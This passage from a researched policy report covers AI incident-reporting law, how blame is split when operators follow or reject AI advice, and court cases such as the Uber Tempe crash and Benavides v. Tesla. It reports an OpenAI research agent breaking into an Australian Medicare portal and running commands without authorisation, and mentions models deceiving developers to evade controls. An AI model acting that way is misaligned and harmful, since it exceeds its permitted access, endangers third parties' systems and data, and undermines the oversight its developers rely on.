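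As worded, Article 73 covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a provider could argue that it leaves out a routine update that replaces the version involved in a death. The Commission's draft closes most of this gap by treating any change that could impair the assessment as an alteration that requires notice. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. A provider that updates its software automatically every week would therefore need a way to stop the next update as soon as a deployer reports an incident, or at least to keep a working copy of the old version.

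### When a doctor follows a wrong analysis

The definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", such as through a person's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis or treatment that harms the patient. In another, an AI system classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

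In a hypothetical case, a radiologist accepts an AI system's finding of "no haemorrhage" and sends home a patient who is bleeding. The patient returns the next day and spends three weeks in hospital. Under the draft, a misclassification is an incident or malfunction, and hospitalisation can count as serious harm to health. The provider must then decide whether the harm would have occurred as it did without the misclassification.

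If radiologists working without AI find 80% of haemorrhages this small, and prompt treatment would have prevented the harm, the wrong analysis probably caused it. If they find only 30%, the patient would probably have been harmed anyway. The draft is unclear about how probable the link must be, because it uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable". Article 73 requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, so a provider in doubt would be safer reporting. A record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output would be better evidence than the percentages. If the radiologist had already written "no haemorrhage", the AI may not have affected the diagnosis.

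The Commission excludes incidents caused by wrong, unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. A provider's argument that a competent radiologist should have spotted the bleeding is weak if the radiologist used the tool as intended. Experiments have repeatedly found that trained doctors follow wrong advice, and Article 14 requires providers to design for automation bias. The argument would be stronger if the radiologist had ignored a clear warning and used a tool for adult head scans on an infant. Even then, the provider would have to show that nobody could have expected the misuse, because the draft includes reasonably foreseeable misuse.

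If the radiologist had rejected a correct warning, there would ordinarily have been no malfunction to report. If the radiologist had caught the AI's mistake in time, there would have been no serious incident, however dangerous the mistake was. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard". Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't require reports of hazards, so an authority would learn of the mistakes that doctors missed but not necessarily of those they caught.

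### Why hospitals and power grids mostly report elsewhere

In the doctor example, if the image-analysis tool is a medical device, as most such tools are, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The patient's injury falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead, which sets its own reporting deadlines of up to 15 days. That regulation's definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", so a doctor misreading a correct result because of a confusing screen can count as an incident.

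The Commission takes a similar approach to critical infrastructure. It reasons that electricity, gas, water and transport companies already report disruptions under two EU directives, one on the resilience of critical entities and one on cybersecurity. The first requires notice within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service. The second requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. The draft would therefore require reports under Article 73 only if an AI system for infrastructure breached fundamental rights, for example by systematically cutting off power in low-income areas.

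Under this reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure has almost no effect. The reading also seems broader than Article 73, which grants the exemption to providers that have equivalent reporting duties. In the grid case, the grid company has such duties, but the software company that made the assistant may not. If the exemption covered the whole sector, an energy regulator could receive a prompt report of the outage that never mentioned the AI. Under the resilience directive, the authority considers the number of users affected, the duration and the area, none of which would show that a dispatcher had rejected an AI recommendation.

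The outage in the grid case would probably not qualify as a serious incident anyway. The Commission counts a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it permanently disables a substation that would take years to replace. An evening without power for 20,000 customers does not meet that test, and nobody has shown that the assistant's advice caused the line to trip.

### What binds providers now

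Formally, Article 73 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, as many guides say. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which applies the Act from that date but postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX and has no later date of its own.

But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, and the amendment postponed that article too, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains. Article 73 therefore appears to bind nobody until December 2027 at the earliest. This is an inference from how the Act fits together, and a court could in theory read it differently. The amendment directly postponed Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to inform.

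The exemption for older systems with unchanged designs extends beyond logging, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Many of today's systems can therefore stay outside Article 73 even after 2027. In the grid case, a provider that had put the assistant on sale two months before the outage would not have had to report it under Article 73.

Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists as two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving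 the incident. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion into Hugging Face to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many recent incidents they had had, where those incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

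As far as public announcements show, the guidance on Article 73 was still a draft in late November 2026, so the 24-hour rule and the medical examples could still change. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a round-up from August 2026, lists new guidelines on transparency, general-purpose models and high-risk classification but none on serious incidents.

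Critics want the final version to cover harm from several systems at once. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft assumes one system and one event. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. Each algorithm might work as its provider intended in such a case, leaving no provider with a malfunction to report.

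### Which reporting rules cover the human operator's actions?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California followed with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws cover developers of frontier models, but not the hospitals and grid companies that use them.

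California sets a high threshold for reporting, the "critical safety incident." This includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's deadline is 72 hours. A California report contains the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

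The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 is voluntary and has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, and the Commission is trying to align the EU's rules with it. The framework builds on an earlier OECD classification that sorts AI systems by how much they act without human involvement. That classification can show that a radiologist was supposed to check the AI's output, but not whether the radiologist looked at the scan.

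Car regulators come closest to asking what the person using the system did. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the June 2025 version of the order, they must report the most serious crashes within five days. A crash can be reportable if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting it just because the driver grabbed the wheel two seconds before the collision.

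| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Information about the human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | None specified in the article |
| OECD framework | Anyone who adopts it | None | The system's level of autonomy |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | None specified |
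| US crash-reporting order | Vehicle manufacturer or operator | 5 days for the most serious crashes | Type of driver or operator; other details in the narrative |

None of the five rules requires separate fields for the AI's recommendation and the person's response. Even under NHTSA's crash order, companies describe the driver's actions mostly in a free-text narrative, which they can ask the agency to keep confidential. The public data may therefore show that a customer was driving and that the automation was on, but not whether the driver tried to override it.

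This omission makes some sense for the two state laws, which are mainly about models that escape their developers' control. It is harder to defend for Article 73, because an authority can't test for indirect causation without knowing whether the person saw the AI's output before deciding. The Commission could add fields for the recommendation, the display time and the operator's response to its reporting template. Deployers may hold this information rather than providers, but they already have to contact providers about the incident and could supply it then.

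### The Medicare portal and the cost of waiting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government agency, the agent turned to the portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and read parts of internal program files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. No person at OpenAI accepted or rejected the agent's plan, so the case is useful mainly for what happened afterwards.

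Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
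| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, which it discovered while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The Australian government learned of it by email 29 days later. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second delay. A 15-day deadline, counted from discovery on 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

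Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information", and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. His explanation is a good argument for letting companies file an incomplete report first, as Article 73 does. During those 29 days, Services Australia left a vulnerable portal online because it didn't know about the flaw.

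The government took another nine days to handle the report. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Staff then rated the incident as low impact, and the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. A legal deadline for companies would help less if the notice still went to an inbox that staff check once a day, so the law would also have to name a recipient with staff on duty and require that recipient to pass the report on.

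Even if the rules above had applied, they might not have required a report. The breach caused no death or injury, so it probably would not have met California's threshold. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers could dispute whether those include a model breaking into someone else's server.

### What Australia proposes

A joint parliamentary committee on AI recommended in early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts might have learned of the breach in August without waiting for OpenAI to decide it had enough facts.

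On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by officials. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The review created no duty to report and set no start date. The government also proposed standards that would require frontier AI companies to report incidents promptly to a new regulator.

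The committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a proposal to stop regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must hand over about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. American pilots who report to NASA have similar protection. The case for extending it to AI companies is weaker if the authority has no other way to discover a breach, because the company's report may then be the only evidence. The recommendations do not change the law, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

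## Who is responsible when the operator follows or rejects bad advice?

A fair judgement of an operator who follows or rejects bad advice depends on what they knew, what they could have found out, how much time and authority they had, and what their employer had trained them to do. The outcome is a poor guide to responsibility, because a dispatcher can follow bad advice for good reasons, or reject it on a whim and avoid harm by luck.

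### The four cases

Advice is "bad" here if following it would lead to a worse result than another option the operator had. This often becomes clear only afterwards. In the invented grid outage, the advice to split the busbar was good unless the switch at substation B was still stuck.

| Case | The dispatcher has less to answer for if | The dispatcher has more to answer for if |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, followed: the switch jams and the line trips | Nobody had passed on the failed test, and training never covered the assistant's lack of data on switches | The shift notes mentioned the failed test and there was time to phone the substation |
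| Good advice, rejected: the switch would have worked, and the line trips | The switch had failed its last known test and nobody could confirm the repair in time | The screen showed the repair and the supervisor was ready to approve the split |
| Bad advice, rejected: the dispatcher avoids a jammed switch, but the other remedy fails | No better remedy was within the dispatcher's authority | A larger cut in generation was available, and training covered how to choose its size |
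| Good advice, followed: the split works | The dispatcher checked the switch first | The dispatcher accepted the split unread and would have accepted a bad one too |

An operator who rejects bad advice still has to choose another action, so the rejection alone doesn't settle who is responsible. According to the assistant's forecasts, the 60 MW cut would lower the line's loading from 109% to 102%. If the effect is proportional, a 100 MW cut would have lowered it to about 97%, and the dispatcher could order that much alone. Doubts about the switch may justify rejecting the advice, but someone should still ask why the dispatcher, who hadn't seen these forecasts, cut so little.

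An operator who follows advice without reading it will rarely be questioned if nothing goes wrong, but may lose their job if equipment fails that day. Philosophers call this difference moral luck. Employers can correct for some of it by also reviewing decisions that ended well.

### Two versions of the outage

Suppose an inquiry into the outage finds that a technician repaired the switch on Saturday, that the split would have brought the line down to 91%, and that the remaining overload caused the trip. In that case, the dispatcher rejected good advice, but how responsible they are depends on other facts.

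In the first version, the dispatcher has 75 seconds to decide, and the assistant gives no reason for recommending the split. The dispatcher knows that the switch stuck on Friday and spends 32 seconds on the phone to a technician, who can't confirm the repair. Rejecting the split is therefore reasonable, even though it turns out to be a mistake. The grid company has more to explain, because its technician had repaired the switch and nobody had told the control room. The provider has to explain why its assistant proposes moving switches without data on whether they work.

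In the second version, the dispatcher has ten minutes, and a correct warning stays on the screen. The dispatcher can read there that a 60 MW cut will leave the line overloaded and that the switch passed a test on Saturday. The supervisor who can approve the split is in the room. A dispatcher who still rejects the split, checks nothing and cuts only 60 MW bears much of the responsibility for the outage. That responsibility could be smaller if nine of the last ten such warnings had been false, because the dispatcher would have learned to ignore them, or if four other alarms were open, because they would take up some of the ten minutes.

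If a dispatcher ignored a clear warning and the company had also given one person too many alarms to handle, each failed in their own duty, and neither's failure reduces the other's blame. Compensation is different, because the shares have to add up to the loss.

### The responsibility gap

In both versions, somebody could have done better, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm even when nobody could have done better.

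Matthias starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other products. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, because they know what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects that. Both judgments assume that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold makes both conditions harder to meet. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if the programmers did their work well.

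A human supervisor doesn't always close the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. He also argues that if an expert could check every diagnosis a medical system made, nobody would need the system. That seems too strong, since a radiologist may find more haemorrhages with a tool than without one. The grid assistant fits his argument only partly. Dispatchers can refuse its advice, and if version 3.2 stays the same between updates, the provider can test it before release, though no test can reveal every mistake it will make.

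One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. A grid company may not know which recommendation will be wrong, but if it knows that about one in 50 will be, it can be held responsible for exposing its customers to that risk. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate question. He has a point, because a company can decide carefully to use a good system and still cause an outage. In that case, the reply shows who must justify the decision to use the system, but not that anyone is to blame for the outage.

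Another reply is that people can share responsibility or accept it in advance. The provider can answer for the model, the company for staffing and the dispatcher for the final choice. If nobody's contribution seems large enough to hold them responsible, a senior person can agree beforehand to answer for the outcome, as Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed for autonomous weapons in 2015. This gives victims someone to question. The arrangement is fair if that person can refuse to put the system into use, but much less fair if a company makes its most junior dispatcher accept responsibility.

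Some gaps may also be tolerable. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society pays for the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. John Danaher went further in a 2022 paper, arguing that it can sometimes be good to let machines make tragic choices so that no person has to bear the moral burden. Much depends on who gains from the gap. Customers might accept a rare, blameless outage if they received compensation and an explanation, but they would have reason to object if the company had bought the system to avoid blame.

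### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, the public seldom accepts that nobody is to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

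Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that maintenance workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

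Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then misled them. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

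According to Elish, the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot seems to have malfunctioned. The same could happen to a dispatcher if a grid company treated 75 seconds as enough time without testing whether it is.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. She also studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public mostly blamed the computer and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before newspapers reported it. Operators in a crumple zone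 can also be partly at fault. Elish accepts that the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to react, but she objects to explanations that stop at the pilots' mistakes.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers want to prevent both gaps in responsibility and misplaced blame by specifying what control people must have over a system. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people thought it was not enough for a soldier to press a button whenever a light came on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

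Tracking means the system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and would behave differently if those reasons or the facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted its photographs correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The grid assistant has a similar weakness, because it recommends the same split whether or not the switch works. A dispatcher who knows about the switch can make up for this, since the tracking condition applies to the people and the software together.

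Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. Drunk drivers who can no longer steer properly are still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots should check in advance that an aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. But pilots depend on engineers and inspectors, and if an engineer or inspector made the check useless, that person is responsible.

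Suppose the log contains the entry "Dispatcher 17 accepted the split at 14:02:40". Tracking depends on what the dispatcher would have done if the switch had been broken, which a single entry can't show. Simulator tests with deliberately wrong recommendations are better evidence. If dispatchers reject splits at broken switches and accept the others, they are responding to the right reason. If they accept both kinds within two seconds, their approval adds nothing. For tracing, the log identifies Dispatcher 17 but doesn't prove that the dispatcher knew what data the assistant lacked. A company could therefore collect thousands of such approvals without meeting either condition.

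Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory doesn't set a minimum for how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and people can disagree about whose reasons count. The grid company may want to avoid the cost of cutting generation, while a hospital on the same line wants no risk of a blackout. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad goal. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find that the term still has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use directly in legislation.

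### Can the AI system itself be accountable?

Most philosophers and lawyers would say that an AI system cannot itself be held accountable, for two reasons. An accountable actor must be able to explain what it did, which requires understanding the question and the reasons for and against its action, and critics doubt that software understands anything. To face consequences, it must also have something to lose, but the provider would pay any fine imposed on the grid assistant. Language models can now discuss moral reasons fluently, which makes the first objection less obvious than it was in 2004 but does not address the second.

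Christian List made perhaps the strongest case for the other side in a 2021 paper that compares AI systems to companies. People hold a company responsible, along with its staff, even though it has no feelings, because it can pursue goals and respond to reasons. List argued that an AI system might also be a responsible agent if it could pursue goals and respond to reasons, including moral ones. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made a weaker claim in 2004, arguing that software can be accountable for harm without being responsible for it, because people can identify it as the source and then modify, disconnect or delete it.

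The comparison with companies is weakest on consequences. A fine can change a company's conduct because the company owns money and its managers want to keep it. Retraining changes how software behaves, but it doesn't hold the software to account, any more than replacing the brakes holds a car to account. List would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or someone else takes on the liability. The grid assistant forecasts line loadings and has no grasp of moral reasons, so even on his view a person or an organisation would have to answer for it.

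### How people assign blame in experiments

Several experiments have tested how ordinary people judge someone who used AI and caused harm. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They analysed 1,356 answers after excluding participants, most of whom had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

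*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. The table gives the public's average ratings.

| Dose the doctor gave | Response to the AI | Tobia and colleagues, US | Tacconelli and colleagues, US | Tacconelli and colleagues, Germany |
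|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the first experiment, either dose scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it. This advantage fell to 0.42 points in the American repeat, but that survey worded its question differently and asked people to imagine a lawsuit, so the drop doesn't prove that Americans had come to trust medical AI less. German doctors were more lenient overall, but they also rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) as less reasonable than accepting it (6.03).

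Neither experiment had a group without AI, so it is unclear whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor or disagreeing with it counts against them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues included such a group in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, in which about 1,300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient. This suggests that disagreeing with the AI hurts a radiologist more than agreeing with it helps. The 73% fell to about 50% when jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so an accurate error rate could be important evidence in a real trial.

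In a 2020 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame when two drivers share control of a car. In their hypothetical crashes, a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian, and each driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. This result fits Elish's account of the crumple zone better than the medical experiments do, because the person got more of the blame even though the machine's error was obvious.

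Real juries might react differently. All these participants read short stories, heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their American participants.

### Does an override record make operators defer?

The experiments suggest that an operator can have a selfish reason to accept advice they doubt. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's mark and the mark proves right, the record of the override may be the patient's best evidence in court. Accepting the mark carries little risk for the radiologist, but the patient may get an unnecessary scan. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's, for instance when a tool predicted that a patient might attempt suicide. *Augmentation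 or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

But a doctor who follows wrong advice may also be liable for the misdiagnosis. Tobia and colleagues point out that their results apply only once harm has occurred. A doctor who is confident the advice is wrong can often avoid both the harm and the lawsuit by rejecting it.

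Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people check more carefully. In a 2000 experiment using a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some participants they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Those participants showed less automation bias than the others. *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews earlier research, likewise concludes that accountability improves how people process information.

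The effect of recording dispatchers' decisions probably depends on whether managers question acceptances as well as overrides. If they do, dispatchers can no longer count on staying out of trouble by accepting recommendations without reading them.

None of these experiments compared people whose overrides were recorded with people whose overrides were not, so the size of the effect is a guess. A grid company could measure it in a simulator by telling half its dispatchers that a manager will see their overrides, then counting how many wrong recommendations each half accepts.

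## How have courts and legislators divided liability?

Courts have seldom had to divide liability between a person and the company behind an automated system, and their rulings don't yet form a pattern. In two American cases, a driver who should have been supervising an automated car looked away and someone died. Arizona prosecutors charged only the driver, while a Florida jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million. Part of the difference is procedural, because a criminal court decides whether a defendant committed a crime, but a civil jury can divide fault by percentages.

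### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

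| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, then holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
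| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms. Uber relied on the driver during that second but did not alert her when the delay began. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the others, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

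The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. On the evening of the crash, Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cabin cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

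Prosecutors considered the company and the driver separately. Polk (2019), a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but her one-page letter gives no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, so no civil jury divided the fault. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

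At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that with one person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time (LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*). The NTSB's findings support both arguments. Investigators concluded that Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, but also that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. She only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she was streaming a television programme while her job required her attention.

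Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers note unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The cabin video showed when she looked down but not what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, on which the programme was playing. According to LAist, her lawyers said that the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. Because of her plea, no jury had to choose between these accounts.

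The road video could also have misled a jury. It shows Herzberg only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same hour found the road much better lit than it looks on camera. Polk had recommended an expert analysis for a similar reason. Federal law keeps NTSB accident reports out of civil damages cases, so the family's lawyers could not have relied on the NTSB's conclusions about Uber if the case had gone to trial.

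### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee, the driver, settled with the plaintiffs before trial. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. A log would record that as human intervention, but McGee hadn't decided to overrule the software after judging its driving. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and led drivers to trust it too much.

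In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the split as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

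The plaintiffs had struggled to get the crash data. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its local copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the record. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered traces of it from the car's computer, and Tesla then located it on a server. The company's lawyer called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that anyone had hidden it. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead and should have warned McGee. It is not publicly known how much the data, or Tesla's handling of it, affected the verdict.

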